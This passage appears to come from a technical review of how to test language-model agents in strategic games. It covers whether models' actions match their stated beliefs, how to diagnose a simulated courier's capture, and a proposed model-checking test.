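Some of the agreement between the models' actions and beliefs is accidental, because a model that always makes the same move will sometimes make the one that fits its beliefs. Kingston and colleagues found 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which a near-equilibrium player varied its action with the situation. In 10 of them, the language model never did. Where the models' actions mostly did vary with the situation, agreement with their beliefs was 19 percentage points above chance for Qwen, 17 above for Mistral and 4 below for OLMo.

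These figures don't prove that the models ignore their beliefs. The belief prompt described an opponent that can't be exploited, while the action prompt left out the opponent's skill, so a model might have assumed a different opponent in each. A model's stated beliefs may also differ from whatever drives its actions. Kingston and colleagues name the difference in framing as the main alternative explanation and plan to repeat the test with matching prompts.

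### Telling the causes of failure apart

Suppose a language model controls the courier. With nothing delivered and the interceptor one step from door 2, it sets out for that door and the interceptor captures it. The principal had ranked capture last. The trace alone doesn't show what went wrong, but changing the test can narrow it down:

| Possible cause | What it would mean here | How to test for it |
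|---|---|---|
| Different preferences | The agent accepts a high risk of capture for a chance to deliver parcel 2 | State the odds of each outcome for every move, so that only the trade-off is left |
| Poor planning | The agent expects the interceptor to advance but doesn't work out that they will meet at the door | Tell it where both would end up after each move |
| Wrong belief about the opponent | The agent expects the interceptor to stay where it is | Tell it the interceptor's rule |

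If the courier stops setting out once it knows the interceptor's rule, it probably set out before because of a wrong belief. If it still sets out when it knows the odds of every outcome, its preferences probably differ from the principal's. A questionnaire about parcels and capture would be a poor substitute for this test, because agents' answers matched their play poorly in the study by Abels and colleagues.

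That study largely controls for beliefs by disclosing the partner's rule, and its final-round comparison removes the need to plan ahead. Kingston and colleagues measure beliefs directly but must assume that the model is trying to win. A model that wasn't trying to win chips would appear inconsistent in their test even if it reasoned perfectly.

None of the four experimental studies combines an opponent, chance and a temporal-logic specification:

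| Study | Opponent | Chance | Temporal-logic specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alamdari and colleagues | no | none described | yes |
| Kamath and colleagues | some hostile customers, but no model of their moves | not modelled | temporal rules, translated into first-order logic |
| Abels and colleagues | partners with fixed, disclosed rules | in one of three games | no |
| Kingston and colleagues | yes, four kinds | in three of five games | no |

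The courier game would suit a combined test because its product game has at most 60 states. For each state, an engineer could describe it to the language model, along with the principal's ranking in plain English, and ask for a move 1,000 times. That takes at most 60,000 queries, compared with the roughly 1.2 million decisions Kingston and colleagues logged in their main runs. If each prompt contains only the current state and the ranking, the move frequencies estimate the agent's strategy, and a model checker can compute the interceptor's most damaging reply.

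The engineer could then compare the agent with strategies known to deliver at least one parcel and never risk capture. If the agent falls short, the engineer could repeat the test with the interceptor's rule in the prompt, and again with the odds of each outcome, which would help identify the cause. The estimate, like any model built from observed plays, would probably leave out very rare moves.
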